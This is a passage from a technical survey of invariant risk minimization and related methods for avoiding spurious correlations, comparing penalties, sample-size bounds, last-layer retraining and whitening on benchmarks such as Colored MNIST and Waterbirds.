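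It also recommends evaluating models in several test environments. On Colored MNIST, a rule that always predicts the opposite of what the colour suggests is right 90% of the time in the usual test environment, even though it depends entirely on colour. A high score in a single environment where the colour correlation is reversed is therefore weak evidence of invariance.

### Extrapolating the penalty

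*Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) starts from a bound on the IRMv1 penalty. If the training risks add up to at most $\delta$, the squared gradient in each environment is at most $2 L_\Phi \delta$, where $L_\Phi$ measures how fast the gradient can change. The bound holds because a smooth function that is never negative can't be steep where it is close to zero. The penalty therefore weakens gradually as the loss falls. Similar training environments make this worse, because a model can then use a spurious feature to achieve a low loss in all of them.

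The proposed remedy is to imagine environments more different than the real ones. V-REx does this with risks, but the IRMv1 penalty doesn't combine linearly across environments, since it averages the gradient before squaring it. The new method squares first:

$$J_e(\Phi) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim P_e}\Big[ \big| \nabla_{w|w=1.0}\, \ell(w \cdot \Phi(x), y) \big|^2 \Big]$$

Here $P_e$ is the distribution of data in environment $e$. One version, mm-IRMv1, penalises the worst weighted combination of the $J_e$, where the weights add up to 1 and may go down to a negative limit $\alpha_{\min}$. With $E$ environments, this equals

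$$(1 - \alpha_{\min} E)\,\max_e J_e + \alpha_{\min} \sum_e J_e$$

The other version, v-IRMv1, uses the sum of the $J_e$ plus $\gamma$ times their variance.

For the shape rule above, $J_e$ is 0.23 in both environments of Colored MNIST. For the colour rule at 85% confidence, it is 0.28 in one environment and 0.49 in the other. The plain sums are 0.45 for shape and 0.77 for colour. With $\alpha_{\min} = -1$, the extrapolated penalty is 0.23 for shape and 0.70 for colour, a much sharper contrast than the sums give.

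The drawback of squaring first is that the gradients from correct and incorrect predictions no longer cancel for the shape rule. A network that memorised every label with 75% confidence would have a $J_e$ of only 0.08, lower than the shape rule's. Under squared loss, every $J_e$ and both extrapolated penalties are zero at an exact fit, so extrapolation can help only before training reaches that point.

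The experiments varied how similar the environments were and how large the network was. In a linear problem with ten weights, bringing the two environments closer together raised IRMv1's error in the core weights from 0.49 to 1.42. With mm-IRMv1, the error rose from 0.22 to 1.01, so it also struggled when the environments were most alike. On Colored MNIST, the test accuracies were as follows:

| Method | Small network (0.3 million parameters) | ResNet-18 (11.7 million parameters) |
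| --- | --- | --- |
| IRMv1 | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| v-IRMv1 | 65.9% | 68.1% |
| mm-IRMv1 | 67.0% | 66.8% |

The differences for the small network are smaller than the spread between runs (1.0 to 1.6 points). IRMv1 lost only one point when the network became almost 40 times larger, much less than Zhou and colleagues found from added width alone. The two studies used different networks and settings, so the number of parameters is a poor guide to how badly IRMv1 will overfit.

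### Results on ordinary photographs

The same paper reran Bayesian IRM and BLOC-IRM using a ResNet-18 throughout. Colored FashionMNIST is built like Colored MNIST but from pictures of clothing. PACS and VLCS are two of the datasets in DomainBed.

| Method | Colored MNIST | Colored FashionMNIST | PACS | VLCS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ERM | 30.9% | 28.4% | 76.7% | 57.7% |
| IRMv1 | 64.7% | 74.3% | 75.5% | 58.4% |
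| v-IRMv1 | 68.1% | 74.8% | 75.9% | 58.4% |
| Bayesian IRM | 66.5% | 75.5% | 76.3% | 56.7% |
| BLOC-IRM | 67.2% | 67.3% | 71.3% | 51.2% |

The penalties more than double ERM's accuracy on the coloured datasets. No method beats ERM on PACS. On VLCS, the best method, mm-IRMv1, reaches 59.0%, 1.3 points above ERM, with a spread of 1.1 points between runs. BLOC-IRM beat every baseline in its own paper but is clearly worse than IRMv1 here on three of the four datasets.

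Settings were chosen using validation data from the test environment for the coloured datasets, and from the training environments for PACS and VLCS. The penalty weight was a million for the coloured datasets and 1 for PACS and VLCS. Someone with a new dataset would have to know which kind it resembles before choosing a weight.

The rerun confirms that Bayesian IRM has a small advantage over IRMv1 on Colored MNIST with all 50,000 training images. It doesn't test the much larger advantage that Lin reported with 5,000 or 10,000 images, which is the result that matters most for scarce data. Du and Banerjee provide independent support for SparseIRM, but only on artificial images with a deliberately added spurious feature.

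## How many examples and environments does invariance need?

Lin's results with 5,000 and 10,000 images do not show how much of IRM's difficulty comes from its penalty and how much from a shortage of data. A method that compares environments has to estimate how a relation differs between them, which takes more examples than estimating the relation itself. Each environment also contains only part of the sample.

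Colored MNIST gives a sense of the numbers. In the pooled training data, colour agrees with the label 85% of the time. About eight images are enough to put that rate two standard errors above the 50% expected by chance. The evidence that colour is spurious is that it agrees with the label 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. If the two rates are $p_1$ and $p_2$, the difference between them reaches two standard errors when each environment has

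$$m = \frac{4\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

images. For Colored MNIST this gives $m = 100$, or 200 images in total. With rates of 84% and 86%, each environment would need about 2,500.

This calculation assumes we already suspect the colour. Otherwise, a learner has to make a similar comparison for every rule it might use.

### Covariate shift

Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, derived sample sizes for ERM and IRM. Their version of IRM considers only models whose squared gradients, averaged over the environments, are at most $\epsilon$, and picks the one with the lowest training loss. Without that limit, the method would be the same as ERM.

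Suppose there are $M$ candidate models. Let $L$ be the largest possible loss on one example, $L'$ the largest gradient of that loss with respect to the scale of the predictions, and $\delta$ the chance that the guarantee fails. The bounds give a total number of examples, over all environments, that is sufficient in each case:

| Case | ERM | IRM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Covariate shift | $\frac{8L^2}{\nu^2}\log\frac{2M}{\delta}$ | the larger of $\frac{8L^2}{\nu^2}\log\frac{4M}{\delta}$ and $\frac{16L'^4}{\epsilon^2}\log\frac{2}{\delta}$ |
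| Confounded or anti-causal | $\frac{8L^2}{\nu^2}\log\frac{2M}{\delta}$, for a biased rule | $\frac{16L'^4}{\epsilon^2}\log\frac{2M}{\delta}$ |

Under covariate shift, the inputs vary between environments but the average label for a given input does not. Both methods then have the same target rule, and the bounds guarantee a risk within $\nu$ of that rule's. With a million candidates, $L = L' = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\nu = \epsilon = 0.1$, ERM needs about 14,000 examples and IRM about 14,600. IRM needs only slightly more because the target rule already satisfies the limit. The learner only has to avoid excluding that rule by accident, so the term with $\epsilon$ does not grow with $M$.

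The guarantee concerns average risk in the training environments. If cows on beaches make up 1% of the data, an average excess risk of 0.01 could come from an excess risk of 1 on those pictures. The result also assumes that every input can occur in every environment, so it does not cover a training set in which cows never appear on beaches.

### Confounding and anti-causal data

The gauge reading is an anti-causal feature, meaning that the label causes it. ERM uses both anti-causal and confounded features, so more data only bring it closer to a biased rule.

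For linear models, Ahuja and colleagues proved that IRM's weights come within $\sqrt\epsilon$ of the correct ones. With the same numbers as before, the upper bound is 28,000 examples for a distance of about 0.32. Because $\epsilon$ is the square of the distance and the bound contains $1/\epsilon^2$, halving the distance multiplies the bound by 16. The number of examples actually needed may be much smaller.

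The penalty is hard to estimate partly because it squares an average. For example, the Colored MNIST rule that predicts from shape with 75% confidence has a true gradient of zero, but the gradients for single images have a variance of about 0.23, so the squared average over $m$ images is about $0.23/m$. With 500 images in an environment and the original penalty weight of 91,257, this noise adds about 41 to the objective, compared with a loss of 0.56. Arjovsky and colleagues suggest multiplying gradients from two separate random batches instead of squaring one average, which removes the upward bias but not the noise.

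The bounds are uninformative for models that can interpolate. A class that can fit any yes-or-no labels on $N$ examples has at least $2^N$ members, so the ERM bound would require $N$ to exceed $5.5\,N L^2/\nu^2$, which is impossible for any useful $\nu$. Ahuja and colleagues extend the results to infinite classes by replacing $\log M$ with a measure of complexity, but a class flexible enough to interpolate has the same problem. The linear result also assumes bounded noise with equal variance in every environment, which excludes the dose and gauge example. All the bounds assume that training finds the best solution.

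### Colored MNIST with three sources of colour

To test the theory, Ahuja and colleagues compared the original Colored MNIST, which is anti-causal, with two new versions. In the confounded version, the colour depends on whether the label was flipped. In the covariate-shift version, no labels are flipped. Each digit gets a random colour, and the image is more likely to stay in the training set if the colour matches the label. The table gives test error in per cent.

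| Training images | Covariate shift, ERM | Covariate shift, IRM | Anti-causal, ERM | Anti-causal, IRM | Confounded, ERM | Confounded, IRM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 47.3 | 42.8 | 78.0 | 77.1 | 65.2 | 65.6 |
| 5,000 | 23.9 | 28.9 | 75.2 | 74.9 | 67.9 | 67.6 |
| 10,000 | 15.8 | 14.8 | 74.7 | 60.4 | 66.9 | 59.3 |
| 30,000 | 9.9 | 11.2 | 69.9 | 49.6 | 67.3 | 47.0 |
| 60,000 | 8.2 | 9.6 | 72.0 | 32.8 | 67.6 | 44.9 |

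On anti-causal and confounded data, IRM had no clear advantage until it had 10,000 images. Even with 60,000, it did only slightly better than guessing on the confounded data.

Lin's results for IRMv1 on the original dataset were similar. But Bayesian IRM did much better than IRMv1 with 5,000 images, so the images contain enough information to reject colour, but IRMv1 fails to use it.

The training schedule may explain part of this failure. IRM ran for 1,000 steps with batches of 512 images, or hundreds of passes over a set of 1,000 images but only around ten over 60,000. The strong penalty began after step 190 at every size, so on the small sets the network may already have memorised many labels by then.

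The covariate-shift version comes close to the test needed for Irma's argument, because shape predicts the labels better than colour does and ERM still relies on colour when data are scarce. With 1,000 images, IRM's error was 4.4 points lower than ERM's, a gap of more than three standard errors. IRM had no consistent advantage with more images. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* reports a similar pattern on a version of Colored MNIST where greyscale networks reached 93% accuracy, which implies little label noise. With 500 images, IRM's accuracy was 72% and ERM's was 69%. With 2,000, the figures were 91% and 90%.

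These small gains may not come from comparing environments. In the same paper, IRM beat ERM by seven points in worst-group accuracy even when the two training environments had the same correlation, so there was nothing to compare. Ahuja and colleagues' regression experiments raise a similar doubt. On confounded data with ten inputs, the squared error in the weights at 50 examples was 0.59 for IRM and 1.48 for ERM, but by 500 examples the errors were about the same. Under covariate shift, where the penalty should add nothing, IRM did better than ERM at 200 examples and worse at 2,000. These experiments used exact least squares for ERM and gradient descent for IRM, so implicit regularisation may explain some of the difference.

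### The number of environments

More examples from the same environments cannot always replace additional environments. Arjovsky and colleagues proved their guarantee for a linear representation of rank $r$, meaning that it keeps $r$ independent combinations of the $d$ inputs. The number of training environments must satisfy

$$|\mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}| > d - r + \frac{d}{r}$$

The environments must also differ in enough directions, a condition called linear general position. Suppose $\Sigma^e$ is the matrix of average products of the inputs in environment $e$, and $c^e$ is the vector of average products of the inputs with the label noise. For every non-zero vector $x$, the vectors $\Sigma^e x - c^e$ from all the training environments must together span more than $d - r$ dimensions.

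With ten inputs and a representation of rank 5, the right side is $10 - 5 + 2 = 7$, so the theorem needs eight environments. With rank 1, it needs 20. So the more information a representation discards, the more environments are needed to show that what it keeps is invariant. Dividing 1,000 examples equally among 20 environments would leave 50 in each, half the number needed to detect a ten-point difference in the Colored MNIST calculation. The theorem assumes unlimited data in each environment.

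Arjovsky and colleagues call this count pessimistic, since two environments were often enough in their experiments. The dose and gauge example has two inputs and a rank-1 solution, so the theorem requires four environments, although two suffice. Rosenfeld and colleagues' count depends instead on the number of environmental features. Ahuja and colleagues' linear result requires at least as many environments as inputs, and for polynomial models of degree $p$ the required number grows like the number of inputs to the power $p$. Their experiments on Colored MNIST, with 392 inputs and two environments, use far fewer environments than the theory requires.

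### A spurious rule that IRMv1 accepts

*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) gives an example where extra environments do not help and IRMv1 generalises worse than ERM even with unlimited data. The example reduces Colored MNIST to two inputs, shape and colour, each equal to $+1$ or $-1$. Shape disagrees with the label 10% of the time in every environment. Colour disagrees with the label with probability $\beta$, which is 0.2 in one training environment and 0.25 in the other.

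A symmetric rule needs only two numbers. It outputs $a$ when shape and colour are both $+1$, and $b$ when shape is $+1$ and colour $-1$. Reversing both inputs reverses the output. Under squared loss, the IRMv1 penalty is zero when

$$(0.9 - 0.8\beta)\,a^2 + (0.1 + 0.8\beta)\,b^2 = (0.9-\beta)\,a + (\beta - 0.1)\,b$$

Both sides are linear in $\beta$, so if the equation holds for two values of $\beta$, it holds for all of them. The solutions include $a = b = 0$ and the rule that uses shape alone, $a = b = 0.8$. But $a \approx 0.96$, $b \approx 0.29$ is also a solution, as is the same pair with the two values swapped. The next table compares the rules by half the mean squared error.

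| Rule | $a$ | $b$ | Loss at $\beta = 0.2$ | Loss at $\beta = 0.25$ | Loss at $\beta = 0.9$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ERM | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Shape alone | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1, very large $\lambda$ | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

IRMv1 selects the mixed rule over shape alone because the mixed rule has a lower training loss. The mixed rule passes the check because IRMv1 only tests whether scaling all the outputs together would lower the loss. At $\beta = 0.2$, the average label is 0.95 when shape and colour are both $+1$, and the rule is slightly overconfident. When shape is $+1$ and colour is $-1$, the average label is 0.38 and the rule is underconfident. Scaling both outputs by the same factor would reduce one error but increase the other, and the effects cancel. The original IRM constraint allows the classifier to be any function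 of the features, so it would detect both errors and select the rule based on shape.

The practical damage is limited. All three rules give the same yes-or-no answers and have 90% accuracy in every environment, so only their confidence differs. Under squared loss, the extra solutions appear only when shape gives the wrong label less than about 14.6% of the time (or more than 85.4%), which excludes the original Colored MNIST. When Kamath and colleagues trained neural networks on images with these probabilities, IRMv1 did about as badly as ERM. Its failure was clearer in networks that processed the digit and the colour separately.

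Even full IRM can select a poor rule when several are invariant. Kamath and colleagues constructed two such rules, one with a loss of 0.47 in every environment and another with a loss of $0.47 + 0.09\theta$, where $\theta$ varies between environments. If $\theta$ is negative in the training environments, IRM selects the second rule, even though that rule's loss can rise to almost 0.50 in other environments.

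### Invariance in a finite sample

A rule can be exactly invariant in the population and still have a different error rate in each sample. Kamath and colleagues took three environments in which shape gives the wrong label 25% of the time and changed the rates to 24.5%, 25.5% and 25.1%, with similar changes for colour. A deviation of half a percentage point is typical for a sample of 7,500 images.

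For a rule that uses shape alone, the best output under squared loss is now 0.51 in one environment, 0.49 in another and 0.498 in the third, so no single value is optimal in all three. Kamath and colleagues found that the exact constraint then selects the rule that always predicts zero.

With a penalty, a rule that slightly violates invariance can still have the lowest objective, but only if $\lambda$ is not too large. For the rule that predicts 0.5 times the shape, the squared gradients in the altered environments add up to about $5 \times 10^{-5}$, and the total loss is 0.37 lower than that of the zero rule. Once $\lambda$ exceeds about 7,300, the zero rule has the lower objective. With 750 images per environment, the squared gradients would be about ten times larger and the limit would be about 730. The penalty weight should therefore increase with the sample size, and a value tuned on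 a large dataset can be far too large for a small one.

### How diversity sets the sample size

*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) gives sharper rates for linear Gaussian data. The learner has to find the $k$-dimensional core subspace of a $d$-dimensional input space. Specifying such a subspace takes $k(d-k)$ numbers. If the environments differ enough, the best achievable squared error in the subspace is proportional to

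$$\frac{k(d-k)}{n\,|\mathcal{E}|}$$

where $n$ is now the number of examples per environment and $|\mathcal{E}|$ the number of environments. This is a minimax rate, the lowest worst-case error that any estimator can guarantee.

How much the environments differ matters as well. The paper measures this by a separation $\gamma$, roughly the largest difference between two environments in the average value of a spurious feature, given the core features. When the environments change how the label affects the spurious features, there is a threshold at

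$$n^* = C_0\,\frac{k(d-k)}{|\mathcal{E}|\,\gamma^2}$$

Below half this number, every estimator has a worst-case error of at least a fixed constant, even with unlimited computation. Above twice this number, some estimator's error falls in proportion to $1/n$.

Suppose four of the 20 input dimensions are core, so that $k(d-k) = 64$. The paper's sufficient condition for finding the subspace requires at least $d-k+1 = 17$ environments, because each of the 16 spurious directions has to vary. With 17 environments, $n^*$ is about $15\,C_0$ at $\gamma = 0.5$ and $376\,C_0$ at $\gamma = 0.1$. The paper does not specify $C_0$, so only the ratio is meaningful. Reducing $\gamma$ from 0.5 to 0.1, which makes the environments five times more alike, requires 25 times as many examples.

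Ordinary regression on $d$ inputs also needs a number of examples roughly proportional to $d$. With one core dimension, $k(d-k)$ is $d-1$, so finding the invariant direction need not take many more examples than regression when the environments are very different. Any extra examples are needed mainly because of the factor $1/\gamma^2$. The theorem assumes that the problem is well behaved near the true subspace and does not cover neural networks. In the paper's simulations, raising $\gamma$ from 0.1 to 0.6 increased the share of core features found from 20% to 100%. Those simulations used four environments by default, fewer than the sufficient condition requires.

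### Selecting variables with a neural network

Gu, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Causality Pursuit from Heterogeneous Environments via Neural Adversarial Invariance Learning*, proposed a stricter test than the one in IRMv1. Their method, FAIR-NN, trains a predictor $g$ against a second network $f^{(e)}$ for each environment. The second network looks for errors that $g$ makes systematically, using only the input variables that $g$ itself uses. With squared loss, for example, the problem is

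$$\min_g \max_{f^{(e)}} \sum_e \mathbb{E}_e\big[(Y-g)^2\big] + \lambda \sum_e \mathbb{E}_e\Big[(Y-g)\,f^{(e)} - \tfrac12 (f^{(e)})^2\Big]$$

If $f^{(e)}$ can be any function of those variables, the penalty equals half the mean squared difference between $g$ and the average label given the variables, summed over environments. It is zero only if $g$ gives the right average in every environment. The penalty is about 0.008 for the mixed rule in Kamath and colleagues' example and zero for the rule based on shape, so a large enough $\lambda$ selects the shape rule.

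Gu and colleagues claim that two environments can be enough, provided that adding any harmful spurious variable changes the best prediction in at least one environment. They also report the same error rate as a regression run by someone who already knows the right variables. Detecting invariance would then require little extra data, at least in terms of the error rate.

The method selects from a given list of variables, so it suits tables of measurements better than raw pixels. Its penalty, like IRMv1's, is zero when the model fits the training data exactly.

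### Computational limits

The best statistical rates may also be out of reach for any practical algorithm. An exhaustive search for the core variables would check up to 4,845 selections if four of 20 variables are core, but about $1.7 \times 10^{13}$ if ten of 100 are. In *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization*, Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a learner can avoid such a search. In their problem, the learner knows two environments perfectly, so there is no sampling error, and must decide whether any set of variables has the same non-zero regression weights in both.

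They proved that this problem is NP-hard, so an algorithm that solved every case quickly could also be used to solve thousands of other problems that most computer scientists believe have no fast solution. The problem remains hard even when the data uniquely identify the true set. If no fast algorithm exists, the error of any computationally efficient estimator can shrink arbitrarily slowly in the worst case. Sparse regression is easier in this respect, because a model trained with a penalty on the absolute values of its weights can predict well without finding the exact set of variables.

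*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* concludes that, for some problems with only two environments, exhaustive search succeeds with a moderate sample but every fast algorithm fails. This result depends on an unproved assumption about how hard a sparse-recovery problem is. In the paper's simulations, the best fast method needed up to 27 times as many examples as exhaustive search.

Both are worst-case results. The 2026 paper lists conditions that make the problem easier, such as having few core features or having spurious features whose correlation with the label visibly changes. FAIR-NN uses gradient methods that work in its simulations, but the 2025 paper notes that they are not guaranteed to find the best solution.

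### Penalising unstable variables

Gu and colleagues' 2025 paper also proposes a compromise that avoids the full search in some cases. It adds a separate penalty for each variable to the pooled squared error:

$$\min_\beta \; \frac{1}{|\mathcal{E}|}\sum_e \mathbb{E}_e\big[(Y - \beta^\top X)^2\big] + \lambda \sum_j w_j\,|\beta_j|$$

The weight $w_j$ is an upper bound on how much predictions vary between environments when the model includes variable $j$. The computing budget determines how many combinations of variables the method examines to find this bound. A small budget is enough if the variables have a suitable low-dimensional structure, but in general the method must examine every combination.

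In the dose and gauge example, suppose the method penalises only the gauge. The weight on the gauge is then $(30 - \lambda w)/32$ until it reaches zero, and the weight on the dose is one minus that. The last column shows the mean squared error if the variance of the gauge's noise rises from 1 to 100.

| $\lambda w$ | Weight on dose | Weight on gauge | Error in training environments | Error with the noisier gauge |
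| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.06 | 0.94 | 0.9 | 88 |
| 14 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 4.0 | 28.8 |
| 22 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 8.5 | 14.7 |
| 30 or more | 1 | 0 | 15 | 15 |

At $\lambda w = 22$, the rule does slightly better than the fully invariant rule even with the noisier gauge, and much better in the training environments. A spurious feature can still carry information about the label after the relation between them weakens. Full invariance protects against the gauge failing completely, which may be more protection than an application needs.

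### When scarce data make invariance too hard to detect

A learner can detect a spurious feature more or less easily depending on how the training environments differ, but the harm the feature does depends on where people use the model. On Colored MNIST, a model that ignores colour is about ten points less accurate than one that relies on it if new environments resemble the training ones. Colour predicts the label less accurately than shape only if its agreement with the label falls below shape's 75%. If it falls to 10%, as in the test environment, a model that relies on colour is 65 points less accurate than one that uses shape.

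With 50 images per environment, chance alone typically makes shape's accuracy differ by nearly nine points between the two environments. The true difference for colour is ten points, so a strict invariance method could easily reject shape as well. If colour's true rates were 84% and 86%, shape would usually look less stable than colour. ERM would then be the better choice if large changes are unlikely after deployment. If colour's relationship to the label could reverse, neither method is safe, because you can't tell from the data which feature to trust.

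Under covariate shift, there may be no unstable relation for invariance-based training to find. In that case, it is better to collect examples of rare inputs, such as cows on beaches, which help ERM directly.

When a relation changes between environments, adding a more different environment helps detect the change far more than adding examples from similar ones. If someone could collect images in which colour agrees with the label only half the time, about nine of them and nine from the environment with 90% agreement would put the difference in agreement at two standard errors.

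## Do pretrained representations change the comparison?

People with only a few hundred labelled examples rarely train a network from scratch today. They usually start from a network already trained on a large general dataset, such as a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet or the language model BERT. This pretrained network supplies the representation, and they use the labelled examples only to fit a linear classifier to it (a linear probe) or to adjust the network slightly (fine-tuning).

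Pretraining could make the choice between ERM and invariance less important. If the representation already contains the core feature, a few examples might be enough to find it, and a linear classifier has far fewer parameters than a whole network. There is fairly good evidence that networks represent core features. But a linear classifier can often still interpolate a small dataset.

### Features and examples in the last layer

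A linear classifier with $d$ features can fit any labels on $d$ linearly independent examples. If the labels are random, it can usually fit about $2d$ examples. Real labels are easier to fit than random ones. In Wald and colleagues' experiment, about 1,000 random features were enough to interpolate the 4,795 Waterbirds training images.

A ResNet-50 supplies 2,048 features, and BERT and its smaller version DistilBERT supply 768 each. The table compares these numbers with the number of examples in some of the experiments below. A "balanced sample" has the same number of examples from every group.

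| Data for the last layer | Features | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Waterbirds, balanced sample of a validation set | 2,048 | 52 |
| CelebA, balanced sample of the validation set | 2,048 | 728 |
| MultiNLI, balanced sample of the validation set | 768 | 3,678 |
| Waterbirds, full training set | 2,048 | 4,795 |
| Film descriptions, full training set | 768 | 70,027 |

In the top two rows, the classifier can fit any labels. Light fine-tuning adds more trainable parameters. A common method, low-rank adaptation, freezes each weight matrix and trains a small correction to it. For one 768 by 768 matrix, a rank-8 correction has 12,288 parameters, and a language model contains many such matrices.

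Wald and colleagues' theorem applies more directly to a linear probe than to a whole network. But it assumes that the learner has no advance knowledge of the core direction, and pretraining can provide that knowledge by making features vary much more along some directions than others. This helps if those directions describe the bird and hurts if they describe the background.

### Retraining the last layer

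Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found that ERM often learns the core feature well but gives it too little weight in the last layer. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on several versions of Waterbirds and tested each network on both ordinary pictures and pictures of birds against a plain grey background. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

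| Training pictures | Ordinary test pictures | Birds on grey |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Background unrelated to the label | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background agrees with the label 95% of the time | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background always agrees with the label | 38.4% | 94% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The network in the third row was trained without any pictures of waterbirds on land, and it misclassified most pictures in its worst group. Yet it recognised birds on a grey background almost as well as a network trained only on such pictures. It must have learned what the birds look like, but its predictions depended more on the background.

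ImageNet contains many kinds of bird, so pretraining may explain much of this result. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained smaller networks without pretrained features. Each image had a handwritten 0 or 1 in its top half (the spurious feature) and a harder picture in its bottom half (the core feature). When the two halves always agreed in training, the networks' worst-group accuracy was 0%. A logistic regression fitted to their features could still classify the bottom half accurately when it showed another digit or a piece of clothing, but not when it showed a car or a truck. With 95% or 99% agreement in training, it could classify cars and trucks too.

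Their remedy, deep feature reweighting (DFR), has four steps:

1. Train the whole network by ERM.
2. Freeze everything except the last layer.
3. Take examples that the network has not trained on, and draw equally many from each group.
4. Fit a new last layer to these examples by logistic regression.

On the standard benchmarks, DFR matched or outperformed the best methods of the time. Retraining the last layer of ImageNet models took minutes on one graphics processor and reduced the models' reliance on backgrounds and texture.

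The data in step 3 have to be new to the network. Kirichenko and colleagues found that reusing the training data worked significantly worse. A likely reason is that the network has already fitted its features to those examples, including the unusual ones it memorised, so the examples can no longer be used to tell which features work on new pictures. Wald and colleagues' two-stage algorithm holds back data for much the same reason.

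DFR can still interpolate, because its new last layer has 2,048 features and only 52 pictures to fit. But the sample is balanced, like Sagawa and colleagues' subsamples, so relying on the background doesn't reduce the weight norm needed to fit it. Unlike subsampling, DFR still learns the features from all the training data and uses the small sample only to train the last layer.

### When retraining the last layer fails

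Later work found that last-layer retraining could improve worst-group accuracy even with a held-out set as unbalanced as the training set, which would make group labels unnecessary. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, concluded that the improvement comes mainly from better group balance in the held-out set. Retraining did not improve on ERM when the two sets had the same group balance. Worst-group accuracy rose sharply when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set and fell when it was less balanced.

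They first considered a different explanation. If a network is trained for long enough, the features of all training examples in a class can collapse to a single point, whose position depends mostly on the majority group. The features of held-out examples do not collapse, so retraining the last layer on them might lead to a maximum-margin classifier that ignores the spurious feature. But on four benchmarks the features did not seem to collapse within the usual training time, and the retrained layer approached the maximum-margin classifier extremely slowly. Theorems about that classifier may therefore poorly describe a last layer trained for an ordinary number of gradient descent steps.

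Two methods balance groups indirectly, although they seem to work without balanced groups. One gives each class the same total weight. In the CelebA training set, blond men are 1,387 of 162,770 examples, or 0.9%. They are 5.7% of the blond class, so giving that class half the total weight raises their share of the total to 2.9%.

The other method, automatic feature reweighting (AFR), looks for examples that the ERM network gets wrong. If $\hat p_i$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct label of held-out example $i$, and $n_{y_i}$ is the number of held-out examples in its class, the weight of the example is proportional to

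$$\frac{1}{n_{y_i}}\exp(-\gamma\,\hat p_i)$$

With $\gamma = 4$, an example with $\hat p_i = 0.2$ gets about 20 times the weight of an example from the same class with $\hat p_i = 0.95$. On Waterbirds, the examples with low $\hat p_i$ are mostly birds on unusual backgrounds. If the network had memorised these examples, $\hat p_i$ would be close to 1 for all of them and the weights would be nearly equal within each class, so AFR also depends on held-out data.

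Reweighting the last layer cannot help if the network has not learned the core feature at all, as happened with the cars and trucks when the halves always agreed.

### Whitening the representation

In *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) propose whitening the features before fitting the classifier, a method that uses neither group labels nor a balanced sample. Whitening subtracts the mean, finds directions along which the features are uncorrelated, and divides the values along each direction by their standard deviation.

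To see what this changes, let $\lambda_k$ be the variance along direction $k$ and $v_k$ the classifier's weight on that direction after rescaling. Without whitening, the maximum-margin classifier minimises

$$\sum_k \frac{v_k^2}{\lambda_k}$$

subject to classifying every example with a margin of at least 1. A direction with a variance of 100 then costs a hundredth as much to use as a direction with a variance of 1. Whitening replaces the sum with $\sum_k v_k^2$, so the variance no longer matters. A ridge penalty has the same preference for high-variance directions, and whitening removes it in the same way. If spurious features are the ones that vary most, as the bound in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* suggests for the most harmful cases, the classifier should then rely on them less.

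The results on fine-tuned networks partly fit this explanation. On Waterbirds, whitening raised the worst-group accuracy of a linear probe by 13.5 percentage points, while the more common practice, rescaling each feature separately without removing correlations, lowered it by about 10 points. Whitening also helped on CelebA. On MultiNLI, where the spurious feature is the presence of a negation word, the classifier relied less on high-variance directions after whitening, but its worst-group accuracy did not change significantly. Holstege and colleagues suggest that negation words may not be a simple feature in this sense.

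Whitening again improved the results on Waterbirds when combined with DFR, but made no significant difference on the other two datasets. Each Waterbirds fit used at most 52 images, so whitening can help even when features far outnumber examples.

### How sample size limits whitening

When there are at least as many features as examples, whitening does less than the formula suggests. The classifier can use only directions that appear in the data, and within those directions exactly one rule gives every example a score equal to its label. Holstege and colleagues' proof shows that the maximum-margin classifier on whitened data is this rule, at least when both labels are equally common. Ordinary minimum-norm regression on the original features gives the same rule.

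Whitening therefore changes the result only if the original maximum-margin classifier gives some examples a margin above 1. In the ten-image example from the discussion of regularisation, every margin is exactly 1, so rescaling the features without centring them would leave the rule unchanged. The rule would still misclassify new images with unusual backgrounds.

Whitening can reduce the margins in Holstege and colleagues' simulation. The core feature is close to $\pm 1$. The spurious feature is close to $\pm 5$ and agrees with the label in 90% of training examples. The rest of the input is noise. With 1,000 examples, whitening gave nearly perfect worst-group accuracy as long as there were fewer noise features than examples. With more noise features, it still did much better than ERM.

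They varied the number of noise features, but their formulas also show the effect of having fewer examples. The next table gives the approximate contributions of the two features to a score when there are twice as many noise features as examples and the noise has the same total size as in the simulation.

| Examples | Noise features | Core feature | Spurious feature |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | 400 | 0.28 | 0.55 |
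| 1,000 | 2,000 | 0.64 | 0.28 |
| 10,000 | 20,000 | 0.92 | 0.06 |
| Unlimited | Twice as many | 0.97 | 0.02 |

With 200 examples, the spurious feature outweighs the core feature, so the classifier gets most minority examples wrong despite whitening. All rows have the same ratio of features to examples, but they differ in the amount of evidence about the two informative features relative to the noise.

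Whitening can also fail when the numbers of noise features and examples are nearly equal. Some directions then have almost no variance in the sample, and dividing by their standard deviations amplifies noise. Holstege and colleagues avoid most of this problem by adjusting the estimated variances before dividing.

Even unlimited data would not make whitening reject every spurious feature. The rule in the last row of the table predicts best on the training distribution, and it favours the core feature because that feature is reliable. If the noise variance of the core feature rose from 0.01 to 1, the same derivation would give contributions of 0.27 from the core feature and 0.58 from the spurious one. Whitening would also leave most of the weight on the gauge in the dose and gauge example, because it removes an advantage that comes from scale, whereas the gauge predicts the response better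 than the dose does.

### IRM on frozen text features

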